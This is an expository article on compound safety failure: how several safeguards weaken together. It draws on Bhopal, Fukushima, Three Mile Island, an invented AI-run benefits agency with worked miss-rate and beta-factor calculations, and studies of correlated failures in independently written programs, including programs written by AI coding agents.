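# Compound safety failure: how several safeguards weaken together without anyone deciding it

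## Layered safeguards and the five kinds considered here

A compound safety failure occurs when several safeguards, each adequate when set up, weaken over the same period and nobody assesses or accepts the combined result. A safeguard is any arrangement meant to prevent, catch or correct a dangerous error. It may be a machine, such as an automatic shutdown valve, or a routine, such as having a second nurse read the label before an injection. The term has no founding text, but the idea draws on nuclear engineering, accident research, studies of people who supervise automated systems, and recent writing on artificial intelligence (AI). It applies to institutions that rely on many safeguards at once, as most that run dangerous systems do.

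### Why dangerous systems have several layers

On January 23, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the breakup of the aircraft defeated two more, which left a single low-voltage switch to prevent a nuclear explosion. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses the accident to show that even four layers of protection can come close to failing. The paper observes that in fields that layer their protections, failure can kill people or cost a great deal of money, the system has many interacting parts, and nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. The last of these probably matters most, because designers who knew exactly how a system would fail could spend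 their whole budget on one very good barrier against it.

Using several safeguards so that one can fail without harm following is usually called defense in depth. Nuclear engineers have worked it out in unusual detail. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels, each meant for when the one before it has failed. The first is careful design and construction, which should keep a plant from behaving abnormally. The second is control and surveillance systems, which should detect and contain any abnormal behavior. The third is safety systems built for foreseeable accidents, the fourth is measures to limit a severe accident, and the fifth is an emergency response outside the plant.

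Under this scheme, the levels should be independent, so that a failure at one does not spread to the next. An operator also may not use the remaining levels to justify running with one missing. The second rule is easier to follow in a power station than in an office, because it takes less effort to test whether a pump starts than to find out whether a reviewer is still checking the work.

Layering safeguards is attractive partly because of simple arithmetic. Suppose one safeguard fails one time in a hundred. Ten worse safeguards, each failing one time in ten, would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use this calculation to explain why AI safety researchers increasingly stack several imperfect techniques instead of looking for a single dependable one. Developers also layer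 safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that combine a safety-trained model with input and output filters and other content monitors. Attempts to get around such protections still succeed at a high rate.

### Holes in the cheese

The best-known picture of layered protection comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who in *Human error* (2000) compares each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because another slice is solid at that spot. An accident happens only when holes in many slices line up long enough for a hazard to pass through them all.

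Reason gives two causes for the holes. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually brief. Latent conditions arise from earlier decisions by designers, managers and the people who write procedures. Such a decision, mistaken or not, may leave a ward short of staff or create a lasting hole in the defenses, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow. A latent condition can lie dormant for years until it combines with an active failure and a local trigger. At Chernobyl the operators switched off one safety system after another, and Reason argues that nearly all such acts have a history that runs back in time and up through the organization. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues describe the levels of that history: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it likely, the supervision above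 it and the influence of the organization as a whole.

The model took about ten years to develop and was directly influenced by John Wreathall, according to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history that also covers the model's critics. The familiar drawing can suggest that accidents are a matter of chance, as if an arrow happened to find a gap. Reason's text is less fatalistic. Latent conditions can weaken a safeguard for years, but people who look for them can find and fix them before an accident.

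### Five safeguards at an invented agency

A hypothetical public agency pays benefits to people who cannot work, and an AI system decides the claims. All the agency's numbers are invented. Before any safeguard acts, the system makes 300 dangerous errors a year, each of which would cut off somebody with no other income. The agency has five safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it is | Its form at the agency |
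|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Continuing observation of a system in use, meant to notice when something goes wrong | Analysts watch the stream of decisions and freeze any that look odd |
| Verification | An independent check of a particular output or fact before anyone relies on it | A caseworker compares each decision to stop a payment with the claimant's original documents |
| Competence bound | A limit on the cases a system or person may decide, set where tests have shown reliability | Unusual types of claim go to staff, whatever the system proposes |
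| Contestability | The practical ability of affected people or staff to challenge a decision and get it changed | Claimants can appeal to an outside panel before their payments stop |
| Accountability gate | A point at which a named person must approve a step and answer for it | A named manager must sign before any payment ends |

Each safeguard has a miss rate of 10%, meaning that on its own it would miss 30 of the 300 dangerous errors. The number of errors that get past all five depends on whether the safeguards tend to miss the same ones.

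Monitoring depends first on information. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat it as a task of detecting signals. The relevant signs have to reach the watchers in time, and the watchers have to notice them and read them correctly, though people are bad at long stretches of passive watching. Somebody then needs the skill and permission to act, and an action that is still feasible. Monitoring can appear to be in place even when all of this is missing. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected complaints from workshops that the US standards institute NIST held in 2025. Participants described uncertainty about what to measure and what to do after detecting an anomaly. An organization chart may still list an analyst as monitoring a system when she has nobody to tell about a run of odd decisions.

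To verify the system's decision, a caseworker needs evidence beyond the system's own summary of the claim, time for each file, enough training to recognize a wrong answer, and the authority to reject it. Even then, people often accept an automated answer instead of looking for evidence themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find the research mixed, since human operators have also caught real errors by automated systems.

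When verification decays, the check usually still takes place. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes review that turns into confirmation under organizational pressure. It calls the result "fictional human oversight", in which a person sits in the workflow but has no practical capacity for independent judgment. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common this is. It does point out that a high approval rate alone cannot show whether a reviewer is supervising an excellent system or has stopped reading. Planting known errors among the files and counting how many the reviewer catches gives much better evidence.

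Competence bounds take a case away from a decider who is likely to get it wrong. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital committee limits an AI tool to certain groups of patients. A bound can also depend on the system's uncertainty. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The machine decides if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For some tasks, people and machine together are more accurate when the person must choose from that set.

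The guarantee, like simpler bounds, holds only while new cases resemble those the designers used to set it. Someone must have tested the system on the kinds of case it will meet, and someone must be free to take the cases it may not decide. Rao and colleagues note that AI models do not always perform in real use as their tests predicted. So the agency's rule about unusual claims could stay in the manual while the claims that count as usual slowly change. Or the rule could hold but the staff who handled the exceptions could leave. A queue would then build up, and the agency might face pressure to let the system decide some of those claims.

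An appeal helps only people who know that a decision has gone against them, understand the grounds and can hold out until the ruling. Appeals over social security payments in Australia are free, but cases involving Services Australia, which administers those payments, took a median of 16 weeks between July 2023 and May 2024, according to figures in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). The people who hear an appeal must also be independent of the original decider and able to overrule them. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) add that members of the public challenging AI companies need ways to organize and sources of information other than the company itself. They write about collective disputes over company policy, so not all of their argument applies to a single benefit claim, but the point about information does, because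 a claimant cannot dispute a calculation that nobody will show them. A right to appeal that exists only on paper is much like the consultations that Cohen and Suzor criticize, in which a company invites comments but keeps control of the agenda and changes nothing.

How much protection a signature provides depends on what the signer could have done instead. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own conduct (including the ability to keep paying attention), and intentions that fit the role. They argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible. By that standard, a manager who signs without power or knowledge is a poor safeguard and is also hard to blame. They also warn of "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that does not work or objecting in a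 workplace that ignores objections by default.

A gate can also weaken when too many people are named as responsible for it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that neither of two formally designated overseers would take responsibility. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend naming who is responsible for the whole system and setting in advance the failure rate at which it must stop. At the benefits agency, the manager might think carefully about stop orders when there are forty a week and not at all when there are four hundred, yet the forms would look the same.

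### Correcting a case and repairing the system

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone halts or overrides a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone changes how later cases are handled by retraining the AI system or changing the task, the staffing or the rules around it. At the agency, verification and the competence bound apply to single claims. When a caseworker catches a wrong decision, the next claimant doesn't benefit unless someone collects these errors and looks for a pattern. Monitoring can support both kinds of oversight. An analyst can freeze one odd decision today and, after a month of such decisions, work out that the system misreads a new form.

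Appeals and accountability are the safeguards most focused on repair, but they can also help prevent errors. Australian law provides for merits review, in which an independent tribunal makes a government decision afresh. Gerard Brennan, a former Chief Justice of Australia quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, held that its purpose is both to give justice in individual cases and to improve agencies' original decisions. Similarly, an accountability gate gives a manager who must answer for wrongful stops a reason to ask for more caseworkers or to narrow the range of claims the system may decide.

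In Australia's Robodebt scheme, appeals settled individual cases without changing the practice that caused them. From 2015 the government raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging income figures from the tax office. Some recipients appealed, and the tribunal ruled against the method. The department responsible kept using it and "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", according to the later Royal Commission, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department also did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. The Royal Commission found that neither department involved had any system for reviewing tribunal decisions, drawing lessons from them or bringing important ones to senior officers.

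The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The next government counted more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Royal Commission found that neither the tribunal nor the ombudsman, the information commissioner or the government's office for legal services had hindered the scheme's continuation. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) reproduces the preface containing this finding.

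For the invented agency, this means that a 10% miss rate understates the value of appeals. Suppose several seasonal workers win appeals because the system misreads irregular wages. The panel overturns the decisions before they take effect, and the payments continue. If the rulings also reach the people who set the competence bound, staff will decide such claims from then on. If they reach the caseworkers, verification will catch the same mistake more often. If the agency stopped circulating its rulings, just as many appeals would succeed that year and the miss rate for appeals would stay the same, but the miss rates of the other safeguards would later be higher.

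## What a compound safety failure is and how it differs from bad luck

Suppose the benefits agency stops circulating its appeal rulings because a manager wants to save a few hours a week. Verification and the competence bound then start to get worse, though nobody chose that. Whether such a case counts as a compound safety failure depends on four conditions, which are a synthesis of safety research and not any one author's definition:

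1. Several safeguards were adequate when people set them up.
2. Each of them weakened over time.
3. A shared cause, or the dependence of one safeguard on another, linked the weakening, so that it was not a coincidence.
4. Nobody with the power to act assessed the joint state (the condition of all the safeguards taken together at one time) and accepted it.

If one of these is missing, the accident is of a more familiar kind. It is bad design if the safeguards never worked, and bad luck if they worked as well as ever but all happened to miss the same error. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the similar term "compound failure" for harm that spreads from one domain to another, which can happen even if no safeguard has weakened.

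Acceptance of the joint state comes in degrees. Five supervisors at the agency might each know that their own safeguard has slipped but not know about the other four. A risk officer might put all five reports in one folder without working out how many wrongful stops now get through. She might work it out and send the figure to somebody who cannot stop the system. Or the head of the agency might read the figure and keep the system running. Only in this last case has someone accepted the joint state, and an accident after that is the result of a gamble, perhaps a reckless one. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) contrast gradual organizational decline with the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers knowingly trade safety for some benefit. Most real cases probably fall between the two, with several people who each know part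 of the situation and could have asked about the rest.

### Bhopal

On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic and volatile liquid, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. The water reacted with the MIC and heated the tank, and more than 40 tons of gas escaped over the city while people slept. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) puts the immediate deaths at about 3,800 and notes estimates of up to 10,000 for the first few days.

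The plant was designed with several safeguards against this. A refrigeration unit kept the MIC near 0°C to slow any reaction, and an alarm sounded if the tank got warm. A scrubber could neutralize escaping gas with caustic soda, and a flare tower could burn it. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of Union Carbide's own investigation, describes what happened to each safeguard. In June the refrigeration stopped, and the MIC warmed to between 15 and 20°C. Staff disconnected the temperature alarm instead of resetting it for a warmer tank. On October 23, when MIC production stopped, they put the scrubber's pump on standby, which meant someone would have to start it by hand. The flare tower was out for maintenance from a date the investigators could not establish. The summary attributes the scale of the disaster to the "incremental degradation of previously well designed safety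 measures."

Economic pressure linked at least some of these failures. According to Broughton, the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity, and in July 1984 its managers were ordered to close it and prepare it for sale. Somebody drained the refrigeration unit's coolant for use elsewhere in the plant. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) also lists reduced staffing, high turnover and poor maintenance, all of which would weaken several safeguards at once even if they were not physically connected.

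The equipment problems were connected too. Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, reconstruct a chain of workarounds that began with the vent pipes. The company's design standard called for stainless steel, but the builders used cheaper carbon steel. Carbon steel rusts, and rust turns MIC vapor into a solid that clogs pipes. Carbon steel seemed acceptable because a steady flow of nitrogen, there to prevent fires, also kept moist air out. Later the staff stopped using the pumps that moved MIC to the pesticide unit, presumably because the pumps kept failing, and pushed the liquid out with nitrogen pressure instead. To build up the pressure, they had to close the vent valve, which interrupted the flow that protected the pipes. The pipes rusted and clogged, so the staff began washing them with water, which the original process had not needed there and which could set off a runaway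 reaction.

How the water reached the tank is still in dispute. Union Carbide suggested in 1985 that somebody had put it there on purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. At the same news conference, the company conceded that the refrigeration, an alarm system and the flare tower had not been operating. The dispute makes little difference to the definition, because sabotage would explain the water but not why so few safeguards were working to protect the city.

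In the accounts of Bhopal cited here, people with power knew about parts of the problem, but nobody listed which safeguards were switched off and asked what protection was left. Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal* recounts that in September 1984 Union Carbide's management received a safety survey of the sister plant at Institute, West Virginia, which warned of a runaway reaction in the same kind of storage system. Broughton writes that the local government in Bhopal knew of safety problems but held back for fear of losing a large employer. The company's investigation describes people who disabled one safety feature after another without recognizing that a hazard remained once production had stopped.

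### Adequate alone, or only while the others work

The phrase "previously well designed," from Loss Prevention Bulletin's 1985 summary, is open to doubt. Bloch (2019), a process-safety specialist, applied a method dating from 2001 in *MIC Storage System Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a table for the Bhopal Medical Appeal, a charity that treats survivors. The method credits each safeguard, usually with failing one time in ten, but only if it is independent of the rest. Counting ten safeguards and two triggering faults at full credit gives one release in 100 trillion years. That figure assumes independence, as does Dung and Mai's calculation for ten AI safety techniques. When Bloch removed every safeguard that depended on something else, or that nobody had shown would work in this accident, the estimate became one release in ten years.

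A single circulation pump accounts for most of the difference, because its failure defeated seven safeguards. Both the refrigeration and the pipework for sending contaminated MIC to the scrubber or another tank needed the pump. When it failed, which it did several times a year, the temperature alarm came on and stayed on until somebody repaired the pump, so it could not warn of anything else. Other safeguards were too small for the job. Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019) notes that the scrubber could not have handled so much gas even if it had been operating, and that the plant's water curtains reached only 10 meters, while the scrubber's stack was 30 meters high.

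Both accounts come from interested parties. Union Carbide, whose investigation the summary relies on, had reason to praise the plant's design and blame how it was run, and a survivors' charity had reason to do the opposite. But the plant's drawings show the dependence on the pump, so Bhopal only partly meets the condition that the safeguards were adequate at first. Refrigeration protected the tank while the pump ran, but that protection was gone by December, and some of the other protection was missing from the day the plant opened.

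A safeguard that seems "individually adequate" may depend on the others to perform well. At the benefits agency, verification misses only 10% of dangerous errors, partly because the competence bound has already sent the strangest claims elsewhere. Without the bound, caseworkers would face claims they weren't trained to judge and might miss 30%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, describes the same difficulty in judging barriers separately. A highly reliable barrier may add less than expected if it shares its main cause of failure with another, and a fully independent one may still be too weak or act too late.

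A safeguard should count as initially adequate if it was adequate under stated conditions that held at the start. An assessor would list every condition the safeguard relied on, including that the other safeguards worked, and check whether those conditions held when it came into use. If they held then but later stopped holding, the safeguard eroded. If they never held, it had a design flaw that took time to show.

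### Cases nearer the edge

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the power grid. The emergency generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of them, along with much of the switchgear and some of the batteries, and three reactors melted down. One event disabled several safeguards that had been in working order that morning. The Goldsboro bomb that Ee and colleagues describe is similar because its mechanisms had not been wearing out before the aircraft broke up.

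Fukushima is a harder case than Goldsboro because the operator knew of the hazard. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, list it among disasters whose hazards people understood beforehand and did not act on. In 2008 the operator, Tokyo Electric Power, calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 meters, far above what the plant could withstand, and its managers asked for more study. The defenses had been too low all along, as the company had learned. They looked worse each time the estimate rose, but this was not erosion, because neither the defenses nor the sea had changed. The agency's competence bound is different because it does protect fewer people if the claims change.

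People dispute whether anything had weakened before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open, the operators acted on a mistaken picture of the reactor, and part of the core melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the accident to develop normal accident theory, which holds that two properties make some serious accidents unavoidable. Interactive complexity means that small faults in separate parts can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that each part affects the next so quickly that people have little time to work out what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. Under this theory, they can happen without any safeguard weakening first. Kroll and colleagues also point out that accidents can happen when every component meets its specification.

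Barkett and colleagues offer what they call a complementary reading, in which the plant's operators had handled years of minor anomalies with improvised workarounds. These became standard practice, until the written procedures no longer described the work. One well-known detail supports this account. A valve had been leaking for some time before the accident, and the operators had got used to high temperatures in the pipe behind it, so they discounted a high temperature they should have recognized as a sign that the relief valve was open. But the damaged reactor had been in commercial operation for only about three months, which left little time for practices to drift in its own control room, though the habits could have come from elsewhere in the company or the industry. Perrow's interpretation seems safer, unless older records show the gap between procedure and practice growing.

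An openly announced plan to abolish a safeguard ought to be the easiest case to exclude from compound safety failure. President Trump has proposed ending funding for the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, a small agency that Congress created in 1990 during the reforms that followed Bhopal. The White House argues that the board duplicates the work of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace safety regulator, OSHA. In WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026), a former OSHA official replies that those agencies mainly look for broken rules, while the board looks for causes that rules may not cover, such as fatigue or neglected maintenance. Congress has kept the board funded each time, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*.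 In June 2026 a House committee approved $14 million for it, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). A named official proposed removing one safeguard, critics objected, and legislators voted, all openly.

In February 2026 the EPA also proposed to scale back its own accident-prevention rules, partly because they overlap with OSHA's, as Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* explains. The administration has also sought to cut OSHA's budget, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration wants to cut OSHA and MSHA budgets*. So the arguments for cutting the board and the EPA's rules each rely on an agency that faces a cut of its own. The EPA does have some evidence for its proposal, since reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the stricter rules of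 2024. But the board was also at work in those years, so the figures do not show how the EPA's older rules would perform without it. If all the proposals went through, every step would have been public, but nobody might have assessed their combined effect.

| Case | Adequate at the start | Weakened over time | Weakening linked | Nobody accepted the joint state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal | In part | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though officials knew parts of it |
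| Fukushima | Doubtful | No, one flood | Shared cause, but no weakening | In part, since the operator knew the flood estimate |
| Three Mile Island | Doubtful on Perrow's view | Disputed | Only on Barkett and colleagues' reading | Yes |
| Abolition of the board alone | Yes | No, one open decision | No | No, the decision is public |

### Why an accident in which everything failed proves little

An investigator who finds that all five of the agency's safeguards failed on the same claim has something that sounds damning. It may be nothing of the kind. If the safeguards are independent and each misses 10% of dangerous errors, all five miss the same error with probability

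0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001.

About one in 100,000 dangerous errors gets past all five safeguards. The invented agency makes 300 such errors a year, so 333 agencies like it would together have about one accident a year even if none of their safeguards had weakened. The investigator of that accident would find that all five safeguards had failed, because an error stopped by any one of them would not have become an accident. An investigator would find the same thing after an accident at an agency whose safeguards had been decaying for a decade.

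An accident is still some evidence of erosion. If every safeguard's miss rate doubled to 20%, the same 100,000 errors would produce 32 accidents instead of one. But how much an investigator should conclude from an accident depends on how common such erosion is. If one agency in 33 had eroded that far, it would have as many accidents as the other 32 combined, so a given accident would be equally likely to have come from it or from a sound agency.

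To distinguish a compound safety failure from bad luck, an investigator needs to know what state the safeguards were in beforehand. This is well documented at Bhopal. It would have been bad luck if a working refrigeration unit had happened to fail on December 2, but the unit had been off since June. But plants that never have a disaster also switch safeguards off, so a dated record of decline is more convincing if a similar plant shows no such decline. One possible comparison is Bhopal's sister plant at Institute, which never let its MIC rise above 5°C, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin, and whose safety standards Broughton puts far above Bhopal's.

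Institute is only one plant, though, and the comparison with Bhopal is not clean. The September 1984 survey found a serious hazard at Institute too, and in 1985 a leak of a different chemical there put about 100 people in the hospital, as the National Research Council notes. It would be far better to compare a large group of plants, using records of each safeguard's condition from before anyone knew which plant would have the accident. Without that comparison, the case for Bhopal as a compound safety failure rests on strong evidence that its safeguards weakened and why, but much weaker evidence of how often such weakening ends in disaster.

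### Whether drift exists only in hindsight

Every large organization has a disconnected alarm somewhere and a backlog of repairs. After an accident, investigators know which of these problems mattered and can arrange them into a sequence that leads to the disaster. If a different accident had happened, they might have found a different sequence in the same records. Critics therefore suspect that investigators read "drift" into events afterward, and that people at the time saw only a series of reasonable decisions.

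People who use the idea concede much of this. The Bhopal Medical Appeal grants that an analysis as detailed as Bloch's is probably impossible without hindsight bias. Barkett and colleagues write that the full evidence for their account exists only after the failure it predicts, and that signs of decline can also be signs of an organization learning. They chose their three disasters, Bhopal, Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX, because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Cases picked that way can show how decline works but not how often it leads to an accident.

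Documents written before the event, such as the September 1984 survey, only partly answer this objection. They weren't written in hindsight, but they are still subject to the selection problem, because there may be many alarming surveys of plants where nothing ever happened, and few people look for them.

A better reply is to find a test that doesn't need an accident, and Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial one. We would expect an organization's safety rules to change when new safety information arrives if it is learning, and when competition gets tougher if it is eroding. At Bhopal, the test points to erosion, because the plant turned off the refrigeration when demand for pesticides was low and MIC had not become any safer to store warm. More importantly, somebody could have applied the test in the summer of 1984, before the accident.

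There is also evidence that pressure need not weaken safeguards. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a utility that ran a nuclear plant. These organizations had the complexity and tight coupling that worried Perrow, and they were under constant pressure to keep aircraft moving or power flowing, yet they had very few serious accidents. In these "high-reliability organizations", as the researchers called them, people treated small errors as warnings, trained continually and checked each other's work. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor could halt a landing.

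Skeptics answer that the researchers chose these organizations for their good records, which is the selection problem in reverse. A good record can be weak evidence of safety. If every miss rate at the agency were 20%, it would expect about one accident in ten years but still have a nearly 40% chance of having none. Near misses give more information. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan looked for them in the history of the US nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental detonation, and found a long series.

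The Berkeley work withstands that reply because the researchers watched people do their jobs as well as counting accidents. Their observations are good evidence that safeguards do not always erode under pressure, but they don't count against the four conditions, which describe something that can happen without specifying how often it does. The carriers also had the money for spare crew and constant drills, whereas the plant at Bhopal was up for sale and short of staff. We may therefore learn little from the carriers about how safeguards fare in an organization that is running out of money.

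## How much protection is left when safeguards fail together

An organization that is running out of money may let each of its safeguards weaken a little, and the combined loss of protection can be far larger than the change in any one safeguard suggests. The joint miss rate is the share of dangerous errors that every safeguard fails to stop. If n independent safeguards each miss a share p of these errors, the joint miss rate is pⁿ. The benefits agency has five safeguards that each miss 10%, so its joint miss rate would be 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, if they were independent.

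If each safeguard then drifts until it misses 30% of errors, the joint miss rate becomes 0.3⁵, or 0.243%. Each safeguard misses only three times as many errors as before, but the joint rate is 243 times higher because the five threefold increases multiply. With 300 dangerous errors a year, the agency would go from one accident in 333 years to one in about 16 months. Each supervisor would still see a safeguard that caught 70% of errors.

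The joint miss rate also depends on whether the safeguards weaken at the same time. If only one at a time drifted to 30%, and staff repaired it before the next one slipped, the joint rate would never exceed 0.003%. This difference is lost when each safeguard's record is averaged over time. Suppose all five safeguards miss 10% in good years and 30% in bad ones, and half the years are bad. An auditor who averaged each safeguard's record would get 20%, and multiplying the five averages would give a joint rate of 0.032%. The true long-run rate is the average of 0.001% and 0.243%, which is 0.122%, nearly four times the auditor's figure.

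### The beta factor

So far the safeguards have weakened together but still missed different errors. They may also miss the same ones. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards for one shared reason a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to allow for it is the beta factor (β), the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a common cause. If each safeguard misses a share p of errors, then βp of its misses come from the common cause, which defeats all five at once. The remaining (1 − β)p are its own. This gives an approximation:

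joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)⁵

With β = 0.1 and p = 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is about 0.000006. The joint miss rate is therefore about 1%, a thousand times what it would be if the safeguards failed independently, even though 90% of each safeguard's misses are unrelated to the others.

| | Each safeguard misses 10% | Each safeguard misses 30% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.001% (one accident in 333 years) | 0.243% (one in 16 months) | 243 times |
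| β = 0.1 | 1.0% (3 accidents a year) | 3.1% (9 a year) | 3 times |

Weakening looks much milder in the second row only because the agency had so little protection to lose. It was already having three accidents a year, when multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities gave one in three centuries. The first term accounts for almost all of these accidents, so a sixth safeguard exposed to the same cause would make almost no difference, whereas it would cut accidents tenfold if the safeguards failed independently. Halving β would roughly halve the number of accidents.

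When safeguards weaken, β can rise as well as p. Caseworkers who once opened the claimant's documents might start relying on the system's summary instead, and would miss whatever it left out. If β and p both reached 0.3, the joint miss rate would be about 9%, or 27 accidents a year.

These values of β are illustrations, since nobody has measured β for an office like this one. The formula is also crude, because it leaves out common causes that defeat some safeguards but not others. Nuclear risk analysts often use more detailed models, which estimate from past events how often two, three or more components fail together.

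Appeals and accountability fit the formula less well than pumps do. The formula treats safeguards as interchangeable parts, each with a fixed miss rate. But a claimant has to start an appeal, and somebody too ill to send documents to the caseworker may also be too ill to appeal. A manager often signs on the basis of the caseworker's note, so there may be no separate judgment to count. Appeals and accountability also help to repair the other safeguards over months, while the formula describes a single moment. If appeal rulings stopped reaching verification and the competence bound, and the miss rate of each drifted to 20% as a result, the joint miss rate would be four times as high even if their failures were fully independent.

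### Errors that are hard for everyone

Safeguards can miss the same errors even when nothing has broken, because some errors are hard for any of them to catch. Eckhardt and Lee made this argument about software in the 1980s, and Ghanem (2026) applies it in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* to AI systems that write and check code. The rate at which a flaw gets past both roles is the product of their separate rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

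A difficult minority of cases is enough to ruin the multiplication. Say that one in ten of the agency's dangerous errors involves irregular seasonal wages. Each safeguard misses 55% of these and 5% of the rest, which comes to 10% overall. Within each group, the safeguards are fully independent. The joint miss rate is

0.1 × 0.55⁵ + 0.9 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5%. That is 500 times what the agency would calculate from five accurate reports that each safeguard misses 10%.

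The order of work can also make one safeguard depend on another. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. An example is a caseworker who opens each file to find "stop payment" already filled in.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers have tested independence directly. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and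 then all 27 ran on the same million inputs. Any output that differed from a trusted reference program's counted as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, while their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such inputs if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote one that shared several faults with other programs.

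Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalize too far from their results. They had tested only one small problem, and most of their participants had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Algirdas Avizienis, one of the technique's inventors, and his former students replied that independence can hold if teams follow the best development practice.

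Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the original specification to AI agents that write and test programs on their own. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 setups, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200-test screen. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the agents made the same geometric mistake of computing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

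The agents' excess of 3.7 times is lower than the students' tenfold excess, but this does not show that the agents were more independent, because one program failed on 10,469 inputs, which raises the number of overlaps expected by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs, 419 inputs caused two or more to fail, compared with about three expected by chance.

Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. More than half of that 387 comes from the one very bad program, which two sound programs can outvote. Voting cannot fix a fault that two of the three share, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs. These results don't give a value of β for the agency, because a vote of three fails when two members are wrong, while a claimant is harmed only if all five safeguards miss the error. They also come from a single specification.

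In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, using 224 programming-contest problems and twelve language models. They varied the programming language and prompt style, and discarded programs that failed basic tests. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did.

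In the same study, a single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time and a majority vote of five did so 91% of the time, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, that share dropped to 24%. Rewording the prompt made little difference. Even the best pairing of models did not beat the best single model, which suggests that improving one checker may help more than adding a second.

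### Whether better models fail more alike
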